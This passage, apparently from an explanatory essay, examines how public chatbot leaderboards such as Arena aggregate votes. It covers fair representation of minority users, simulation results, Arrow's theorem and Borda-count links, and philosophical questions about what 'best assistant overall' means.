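Their method adapts one by Jiang and colleagues, who assumed that every user's complete ranking was known. It starts from a lottery, a collection of possible lists with a probability for each. The lottery is stable if, on average over the draws, at most 1/k of users prefer any given outside model to the list drawn. When users rank the candidates, a stable lottery always exists, even if no single stable list does. A public leaderboard needs one fixed list, so the method builds it from several lotteries:

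1. It computes a lottery, stable to a close approximation, over lists that fill about half the places.
2. It picks the list from this lottery that leaves the fewest users unserved. A user counts as served if the picked list is at least as good for them as about a quarter of the draws. Users judge each list by the model they like best on it.
3. It sets the served users aside and repeats the first two steps for everyone else, using about half the places that remain.
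4. It stops when the list is full.

For any one user, a randomly drawn list falls in their worst quarter at most a quarter of the time. Random lists therefore leave at most a quarter of users unserved on average, so at least one list must leave no more than a quarter unserved. After two rounds, at most a sixteenth of users are unserved, and after three, at most a sixty-fourth.

The same figures lead to the guarantee. Any served users who still prefer an outside model, x, to the list picked for them must also prefer x to about a quarter of the draws. In the first round, which has k/2 places, at most 2/k of users on average prefer x to a draw from the stable lottery, so at most 4 × 2/k, or 8/k, of users can be served in that round and still prefer x. The second round has only k/4 places, which doubles the limit to 16/k, but at most a quarter of the population remains, so this round adds at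 most 4/k. Later rounds add at most 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of at most 16/k.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn such lists into a ranking in two ways. The checkpoint method computes separate lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 models and joins them in that order, skipping any model already placed. The top six, for example, always include both models from the list of two, so anyone who prefers a model outside the top six to all six also prefers it to those two. The models added from each list are placed in arbitrary order.

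The one-at-a-time method adds one model per round, chosen for the users the ranking doesn't yet serve. In the 60/40 population, it is meant to place model a first, for the majority, and then model f, for everyone else. It has no comparable guarantee, but it did slightly better in the paper's tests.

### What the guarantee is worth

A limit of 16/k has no effect until the list has more than 16 models, because for shorter lists it allows all users to prefer the same model outside the list. For a list of 32, it ensures that no outside model is preferred by more than half of users, whereas local stability would allow only 3%. Sampling error raises the factor from 16 to about 19 or 39, depending on the accuracy chosen. The checkpoint method multiplies the original 16 by four, to about 64. The paper's simulated leaderboards have only 20 models, so the guarantee for rankings does not constrain any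 of them.

Better lists exist in theory. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) observes that the factor of 16 already implied that some list of 32 candidates always exists to which no majority prefers an outsider. Its title gives the improved number, and Song, Nguyen and Lin have since lowered it to five. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) presents their theorem, which says that some list of k candidates always keeps the largest share preferring an outsider down to

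1 − (k − 1) / k^(k/(k−1))

The table compares this limit with the others.

| Length of list | Local stability | Factor of 16 | Song, Nguyen and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | No limit | 46.5% |
| 10 | 10% | No limit | 30% |
| 20 | 5% | 80% | 19% |
| 32 | 3% | 50% | 13% |

The theorem makes the idea more credible for the short lists that people read, but it doesn't show how to find such a list from a few comparisons per user. A ranking also requires the top five to be part of the top ten, but the theorem applies to each length separately, so the best list of five may not be part of the best list of ten.

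### Tests on simulated Arena users

The method chooses each pair of models based on earlier answers, so researchers can't run it on votes Arena has already collected. Arena's public votes also don't show anyone's full preferences. For the 2025 release used here, Arena groups votes by conversation and assumes each conversation comes from one person and covers one topic.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore simulated users. They took the top 20 models in the release and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They assigned each simulated user to one category, with a probability set by the category's share of the votes, and gave the user a personal ranking that varied randomly around the category's ranking. A number φ controlled how much it varied, since each additional pair of models in the opposite order from the category's ranking made a personal ranking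 less likely by a factor of φ.

| φ | Pairs, out of 190, on which a typical user differs from their category | Pooled ranking | Both new rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Fails for the top four and top five | Pass at every length |
| 0.5 | 17 | Fails for the top five | Pass at every length |
| 0.9 | 71 | Passes at every length | Pass at every length |

At φ = 0.9, users within each category differ so much that no large group wants the same missing model. Every ranking therefore looks better, even though fewer people may get their favourite.

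The category rankings help explain the failures. For each model, the next table shows the share of simulated users in categories where it came first, and its place in two of the rankings at φ = 0.1. The places in the one-at-a-time ranking come from a single run.

| Model | Ranked first in categories with | Pooled ranking | One-at-a-time ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% of users | 1st | 1st |
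| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 30% | 6th | 2nd |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 20% | 2nd | 3rd |
| o3 | 5% | 4th | 7th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 5th | 4th |
| Grok 3 preview | 0% | 3rd | 8th |

If users matched their category's ranking exactly, at least 30% would prefer the March preview of Gemini to every model in the pooled top five. That share is within the 33% limit for a list of three but above the limits of 25% for four and 20% for five, so the stability ratio would be at least 1.2 for the top four and 1.5 for the top five. If users differed a little from their category's ranking, the share and the ratios would be slightly lower.

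On the same assumption, the new top three would include the favourite model of 84% of users, compared with 54% for the pooled top three. This would help users who are willing to try three models.

However, the users whom the pooled ranking failed did not lose much, because its top two included their second choice. In one of the two categories that put the March preview first, the second choice was the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the pooled ranking. In the other, it was ChatGPT-4o, which came second in the pooled ranking. Local stability doesn't distinguish these users from the 40% in the opening example, who were left with their three least favourite models.

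Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* counts 128,287 comparisons of 53 models in the release. A category with 2% of them would have about 100 votes per model, which gives a margin of error of roughly 65 points either way. The simulation treats the resulting order as the true preferences of people in that category.

Haghtalab and colleagues also tested lists on simulated populations, each made up of equal groups with random central rankings. The pooled ranking failed at many list lengths when φ was 0.1 or 0.5, while the new lists passed throughout. Taking each group's favourite worked well when members of a group had similar rankings but failed at φ = 0.9, so knowing the groups in advance is not enough if their members differ a lot.

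### Fewer categories, a different result

An unofficial project, *Pluralistic Leaderboards Explorer*, repeated the simulation with 20,000 votes from the same Arena release but sorted the prompts into only 12 categories. It also used a small collection of votes on expert prompts. The table gives the worst stability ratio at any length, where a ratio above 1 is a failure.

| Votes | φ | Pooled ranking | Checkpoint method | One-at-a-time method |
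|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena release, 12 categories | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Arena release, 12 categories | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Arena release, 12 categories | 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| Expert prompts, 19 categories | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Expert prompts, 19 categories | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Expert prompts, 19 categories | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.17 |

The pooled ranking never fails here, while each of the new methods fails once. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads nine of the 12 categories, so a list has little disagreement over first choices to represent. The expert results deserve little weight because they rest on 605 votes, about 32 per category.

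The project has had no peer review, and its main figures come from single runs, so it doesn't refute the original experiment. But it suggests that the pooled ranking's failure depends on how the researchers divide the prompts. Neither simulation shows how often the ranking fails real people, because each simulated "user" is a kind of prompt, whereas most people write several kinds.

### Can a site collect the votes?

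The number of comparisons each user has to make grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. In one simulated run of the checkpoint method, Haghtalab and colleagues sampled 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and at most 95. Since half of them made at least 24, the run used at least 469,000 comparisons to rank 20 models.

Arena has collected far more votes than that in total, but most of its visitors vote only a few times. The one-at-a-time method is less demanding, with a median of five, but the simulated run needed 74,150 users. With either method, the site would have to recognise people from one vote to the next, choose their pairs accordingly, and collect new comparisons whenever an important model appeared.

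Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that many existing collections of votes can't be extended in this way. They leave open how to represent minorities fairly using such data.

The method also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of all the models and always votes by it. Real votes depend on the prompt and on how well a model happens to answer it. Suppose 40% of users prefer f to each of five listed models but choose it in only 80% of comparisons. Each of them would pick f over all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The measured share would then be 13% instead of 40%, and a list that should fail against the 20% limit would pass.

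The paper deals with changes of task by noting that a "user" can stand for a person with a particular task, so someone who writes both code and poems would count as two users. This works provided that the site compares answers to similar prompts. It doesn't deal with random variation between one answer and the next, and the paper leaves both this and prompt-dependent preferences to future work.

### Who gains from a stable list?

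Local stability doesn't protect people who use only the first model on the list. For a list of one, the limit is 100%, so any model may come first. In the ten-group population, the ranking f, a, b, c, d, e satisfies local stability at every length, even though every user ranks f fourth out of six. The methods did better in the simulations on Arena data, where the paper's sample rankings all kept Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place, a sensible choice that local stability didn't require.

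People who try several models gain more, but they have to find the right one themselves. A programmer looking at the list a, b, f can't tell that f was included for programmers. P2L would rank the models for the programmer's own prompt, but Haghtalab and colleagues prefer a single list that represents every sufficiently large group, including groups that nobody has identified.

Models that many people like but few like best can fall in a ranking designed to represent users who disagree. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards Explorer*, GPT-4.1 fell from 7th in the pooled ranking to 19th with the one-at-a-time method at φ = 0.1. The exact place may mean little, because that method puts any models it hasn't chosen at the end, in arbitrary order. The new ranking would be a poor guide for someone choosing one model for a whole office, who might still prefer an all-rounder because colleagues have different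 tastes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* identifies a set of top models rather than a precise order, and chooses them to hold up when the mix of voters or tasks changes.

Large minorities may also want more than one place. In the 60/40 population, the list a, b, c, d, f is locally stable because it includes everyone's favourite, but only one of its five models suits the 40%. A stricter condition, proportionality for solid coalitions, would give them two places, for f and e. Under this condition, a group that prefers the same models to all others earns one place if it exceeds 1/(k + 1) of the users, two if it exceeds 2/(k + 1), and so on, up to the number of models it agrees on.

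Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this stricter condition is much harder to check. Even if the site could have an unlimited number of users each rank k models it chose, no fixed procedure could always determine whether a list of k models meets the condition.

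## Can "best assistant overall" mean anything when purposes differ?

A ranking that represents minorities still puts one model first, as the pooled ranking does. Whether that model is the "best assistant overall" depends on what people mean by the phrase. They use it to make at least four different claims, and votes support some of these much better than others.

### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts on a site are requests for a birthday poem and the other 10 are medical questions. Voters choose model X over model Y in 60% of votes on poems and 30% of votes on medical questions. X then wins 57% of all votes and is 49 points ahead in the pooled ranking. The table lists what "X is better overall" could mean.

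| Meaning | Is it true in the example? | Can votes support it? |
|---|---|---|
| X has more of an underlying quality that helps with everything | Doubtful, because that quality should also help with medical questions | Partly, if different kinds of prompt produce similar rankings |
| X is more likely to win a random vote under this prompt mix | Yes, with a 57% chance | Yes, directly |
| X gives users more benefit in total | Unknown until someone decides how much a better poem and a better medical answer matter | Not by themselves |
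| X is better for every purpose | No | Only for purposes that have enough votes of their own |

Arena's votes give some evidence that assistants differ in general quality, because models across the whole table rank in much the same order for software questions as for creative writing. Among the top ten models, the two orders barely agree, so a 20-point lead there is weak evidence that one model is better overall. Haghtalab and colleagues think that no single quality may explain people's preferences, because people want different things, such as formality or warmth.

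When a leaderboard lists more than two models, a model's chance of winning a random vote depends on which rivals it meets as well as on the mix of prompts.

People at Arena have made claims of different strengths. In Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a 2024 interview, co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos said of the site's voters, "We represent the people that come and vote." That claim covers only a random vote on the site. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena made a stronger claim, that a good benchmark "should help people find the best model". The podcast's hosts went further in the notes to a later episode, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, writing that the industry trusts Arena to answer which model is "actually best for real-world use cases".

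### The case for one ranking

A single score is a good summary for most of the table, because more computing power and better training data tend to improve a model at many tasks at once.

Most people also want one default assistant. They open the same app for a recipe, a work email and a child's homework, and they don't know what they will ask next month. An office that buys one subscription for everyone is in the same position. Both have to weigh different purposes against one another, and an average is a reasonable way to do it. The small gain from the Prompt-to-Leaderboard router suggests that they also lose little on average by sticking to one model.

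An average also has a definite meaning if the publisher states what went into it. Statistical offices measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods that no household buys exactly, but the result is still a fact about prices, and anyone who dislikes the basket can propose another. Similarly, an Arena score measures how often a model wins against the listed rivals on the prompts that visitors typed. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that these visitors don't reflect the general population.

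The comparison with inflation is imperfect because statistical offices survey households to find out what belongs in the basket, while Arena's prompt mix depends on who visits and what they type.

A single public leaderboard also lets outsiders look for mistakes, because everyone sees the same number. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, which it says lets anyone audit the board. Most of the votes remain private, so outsiders can check the method more thoroughly than the current scores. Even so, Singh and colleagues could document unequal treatment of developers partly because all the developers competed on one public board. In slides presenting that work, they accept that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if organisers do it properly. A ranking computed for one person's prompt gets no such scrutiny, because nobody else sees it.

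Angelopoulos also gave a reason for leaving the average alone. When interviewers asked why Arena didn't yet correct for style by default, he said that doing so would introduce Arena's own opinion. One of the speakers replied that there was no neutral choice. That seems right, and it applies to the prompt mix too. In the example above, counting every vote equally gives poems 90% of the weight, and someone has to decide whether that is appropriate.

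Together, these arguments make a good case for publishing a pooled ranking as a measure of which assistants win votes, and for using it as a default for people whose needs resemble Arena's mix of prompts. They don't show that the leader is best in any of the other three senses.

### When preferences form a circle

Suppose people use assistants for three equally common purposes, and everyone with the same purpose ranks the models in the same order.

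| Purpose | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | X | Y | Z |
| Coding | Y | Z | X |
| Translation | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y for writing and translation, so it wins two thirds of the votes between them. Y beats Z by the same margin because it wins for writing and coding, and Z beats X, also by that margin, because it wins for coding and translation. Each of these results, taken alone, implies a lead of 120 points on Arena's scale.

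No three scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The Bradley–Terry model fits best by giving all three the same score, which predicts that each pair will split its votes evenly. More votes would only reduce the uncertainty around the tie. Each purpose has a clear best model, but a reader who sees the tie might conclude that it makes no difference which one they choose. The fitted ranking predicts votes no better than a coin toss, even though knowing the purpose would be enough to predict every vote.

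In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) address cycles in tests where an AI judge compares answers. They reword each prompt in several ways, discard the versions that produce too many cycles in the judge's choices, and fit a ranking to the rest. This may help when a judge is inconsistent, but not in the example, where the preferences for each purpose are consistent and the cycle appears only when a site pools them.

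### Why the scores come out equal

The tie reflects a link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate below it. The totals rank the candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to a rival.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by their average win rates if every pair is equally likely to meet. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. A model with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against the same field, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual average win rates.

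In the three-purpose example, each model wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and one third against the other. All three have an average win rate of one half, so their scores are equal. Arena gives rare pairs more weight, which brings its votes close to the condition in the proof. Its pooled ranking therefore approximately orders models by their average win rate against all the others on the leaderboard, even if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe any actual voter.

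Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data used to fit the scores. On a pooled leaderboard, that includes who voted and what they wanted the answer for.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

When the prompt mix changes, the average win rate can rank an assistant last even though most voters choose it over the top-ranked one. Suppose writing now makes up 40% of the votes in the example, and coding and translation 30% each. X beats Y with 70% of the votes, Y beats Z with 70%, and Z beats X with 60%. The average win rates are 55% for X, 50% for Y and 45% for Z, so X comes first and Z last, about 47 rating points behind X.

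If the site then removed Y and all its votes, Z would lead X by 70 points, even though no voter had changed their mind about X or Z.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem applies when at least two voters, but not infinitely many, rank three or more options. It asks for a rule that meets five conditions:

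- **Any preferences allowed:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **A full ranking:** the result places all the options in a consistent order, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
- **Independence:** the order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the result always follows.

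No rule can meet all five. The Borda count, and with it the pooled ranking, violates independence, which is why removing Y can reverse the order of X and Z. This matters because Arena regularly adds and retires models. In principle, a developer could help X by entering several models similar to Y, which X usually beats and Z usually doesn't.

The "voters" in Arrow's theorem can be one person's purposes as well as different people. Someone who writes, codes and translates equally often, and knows only which model is better for each task, has the same difficulty ranking the models overall as the site does.

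Overall rankings are still possible despite the theorem. Its first condition requires a rule to work for every conceivable set of preferences, and real ones may be more orderly. If models differed only in the length of their answers, and each person preferred answers closer to their own ideal length, majority preferences could never form a cycle, as Duncan Black showed in 1948. If every purpose ranked the models in the same order, that order would be the overall ranking. The problem arises when different purposes rank the models in conflicting orders, which on Arena seems to happen mostly near the top.

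A publisher can also accept that the order of two models depends on which other models are ranked, as long as readers know this. Arrow's result is a problem for a leaderboard only if its publisher claims that the order of any two models depends on those two alone.

Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. If we knew how much each user benefited from each model, measured on the same scale for everyone, we could add up the benefits. X's and Z's totals wouldn't depend on whether Y was on the board. Arena's votes don't contain this information.

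### Votes carry no stakes

A leaderboard counts a vote on a dangerous medical answer the same as a vote on a dull poem. In the first example, voters prefer X's poem 54 times and Y's 36 times, a difference of 18. They prefer Y's medical answer seven times and X's three times, a difference of four. If a better medical answer is worth more than four and a half times as much as a better poem, Y does more good in total, even though X leads by 49 points. This holds even if every voter can tell which medical answer is right.

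Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a hypothetical assistant for American students applying to university. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for their studies. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer other content, so a developer who follows the votes would remove the information. Removing it would make little difference to the majority but could seriously harm the students who need the grant.

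Votes sometimes rank models by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens if every model's benefit varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other models. That may be roughly true of similar all-rounders, but it isn't true when a leaderboard compares an all-rounder with a specialist that is extremely useful to a few people and useless to the rest. The researchers also prove that the fitted ranking may put two options in the wrong order even if most votes on every pair favour the option with the higher average benefit.

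Votes can hide large differences in benefit, as in this example based on a proof by Gölz and colleagues. Model A gives 20% of users the full possible benefit, while its rivals give them none. The other 80% get nothing from A and a tenth of the possible benefit from each rival. A's average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If people's choices depend on benefit as strongly as in the paper's setting described earlier, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second 38%. A therefore wins half of its votes and ties in the pooled ranking with models that provide less than half its average benefit.

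Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as "distortion". They divide the highest average benefit any option could provide by the average benefit of the option a voting rule picks, and take the worst case over all populations. In the same setting, their results imply that the leader of a Bradley–Terry ranking always provides at least 16% of the best possible average. No rule that uses one vote per person can guarantee more than 40%.

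A rule called maximal lotteries reaches that limit, but it picks a model at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival is expected to beat the pick in more than half of votes. In the three-purpose circle, it would choose each model a third of the time. This is a fair way to pick a model for someone whose purpose is unknown, but it doesn't rank the models.

The 16% guarantee assumes that a site draws the two models in each pair independently. With some other ways of drawing pairs, the loss has no limit. Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for Arena, although Arena's weighting of rare pairs should remove much of the risk.

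There is also an argument for ignoring the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that letting those with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous. A site that asked voters how much each answer mattered would also have to trust them not to exaggerate, and two voters who cared equally might still choose different ratings, such as "very important" and "fairly important".

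In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as votes. This should help when voters believe a confident mistake. But accuracy doesn't measure how much an error matters, and a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film date.

### Training towards the average

When developers train a model to do well on a combined score, its users get whatever compromise is built into that score. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied votes in which raters had judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained models to score answers, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

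| Votes used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

Meta's customised version of Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a developer aiming at Arena's average. In April 2025 it reached second place with long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd when Arena tested it. A few weeks later, Arena wrote that any substantial gain in score had to come from substantial improvements to a model. Maverick is hard to reconcile with that, unless "improvement" means anything that wins votes. Under the April 2026 rules, a developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. A developer could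 still release the crowd-pleasing version to the public, which might be worse for people who want short answers or reliable code.

### Good at what?

Some philosophers would say that "the best assistant" is incomplete in the same way as "the biggest". In "Good and Evil" (1956), Peter Geach argued that "good" works like "big" and not like "red". We can check whether something is red without knowing that it is a car, but we need to know what fleas are like before we can call one big. On Geach's view, a thing can likewise be good or bad only as a thing of some kind.

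Judith Jarvis Thomson developed a related view, most fully in *Normativity* (2008). She argued that whatever is good is good in some way, for example good at chess, good for a patient or good for cutting bread. Some kinds of thing come with a standard, so anyone who knows what a toaster is also knows roughly what a good one does. But we can't say what would make one pebble better than another without adding a purpose, such as skimming it across a lake.

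Other philosophers believe that some things are simply good, such as a world with less suffering in it. They could still accept Geach's point about assistants, which people normally judge by what they can do.

Like "toaster" and unlike "pebble", the term "general-purpose assistant" seems to come with some standards. A good one understands what people ask, follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and copes with a wide range of common tasks. An assistant that writes superb sonnets and fails at everything else is a bad general-purpose assistant. These standards are enough to separate good assistants from bad ones, which is why it makes sense to say that current models are better than those of 2023.

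The idea of a general-purpose assistant doesn't determine how much a small advantage in coding is worth in poetry. The decathlon has a similar problem, since the idea of a good all-round athlete doesn't determine how many centimetres in the high jump equal a tenth of a second in the 100 metres. Athletics officials settled this with a published scoring table. A different table could produce a different champion, but "best decathlete" still has a clear meaning because everyone knows which table applies. A leaderboard with a stated prompt mix could define "best assistant" in the same way, but the definition would depend on the publisher's choice of weights, and people with other needs would have no reason to adopt it.

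In her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering value. A covering value can have several parts. Being a good philosopher, for example, might combine originality with clarity. Two people who disagree about which assistant is better may therefore be using different covering values. The Decoder quotes a critic who found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on Arena. His assessment was based on his own work and Arena's ranking on its visitors' votes, so both could be right.

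Even people who agree on the covering value may be unable to rank two options. Suppose someone who writes novels and programs finds one assistant better for the novels and another better for the programs, and thinks neither is better for her work as a whole. If the two were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one, such as answers that arrive a second sooner, would make it better. But she may reasonably feel that the improvement doesn't settle the matter. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. John Broome has argued instead that "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is for someone with thinning hair.

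On either view, a single score misrepresents the situation. If two models have the same score, one extra point for either always puts it ahead. Arena reports ties, but they come from overlapping margins of error and can disappear as votes accumulate. More votes wouldn't help the novelist, because she isn't short of data about the models.

### Ranking only what is better for every purpose

A leaderboard could avoid weighing purposes against each other by ranking model X above model Y only if X is better for every purpose on a published list. If each model is better for at least one purpose, the leaderboard would rank neither above the other. Mathematicians call the result a partial order.

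If every purpose has the same set of models and every pair meets equally often, this partial order contains exactly those claims that a change in the mix of listed purposes can't reverse. This follows from the link with the Borda count. If X has a higher score than Y for each purpose, it also has a higher average win rate for each purpose. Any weighted average of those win rates then favours X, so X ranks above Y under every possible prompt mix. If Y is better for even one purpose, a site with enough prompts of that kind would put Y ahead.

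Applied to four leading models on Arena's software and creative writing boards of November 2026, the rule produces the following results:

| Pair | Better for software | Better for creative writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder | Carbon | Carbon | Carbon above Muse Wonder |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra | Carbon | Carbon | Carbon above Astra |
| Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder above Astra |
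| Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 | Carbon | Fable 5.2 | Unranked |
| Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 | Muse Wonder | Fable 5.2 | Unranked |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra | Fable 5.2 | Unranked |

No model beats Carbon or Fable 5.2 for both purposes, so a reader could limit the choice to those two. Adding a third purpose, such as web development, can only remove rankings between models. Astra came sixth on the web development board and Muse Wonder wasn't in the top ten, so Muse Wonder would no longer rank above Astra.

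When a model must do better for every purpose to rank above another, a long list of purposes would leave few leading models ranked against each other. If ten purposes ordered the models independently, only one pair in 512 would have the same order for all ten. Real purposes are far from independent across the whole table, so most current models would still rank above most old ones. But among the top ten models on the overall board, fewer than half of the pairs would be ranked even if software and creative writing were the only purposes.

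Some of the remaining rankings could also be due to chance. Carbon led Muse Wonder for software by only 4 points, which is far too little to be sure of with so few votes. A careful publisher would require a clear lead for every purpose, which would leave even more pairs unranked. The rankings also depend on which purposes the site includes. A developer whose model excels at one unusual task would want the site to include that task, because no other model could then rank above it.

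Someone choosing between two unranked models still has to decide how much each purpose matters. A leaderboard could make that decision easier by publishing the prompt mix at which the two models swap places. For Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2, the estimate from the November votes was a mix with about 34% creative writing. People who use an assistant for creative writing in a larger share of their requests would do better with Fable 5.2, provided their other requests resemble the rest of Arena's prompts.
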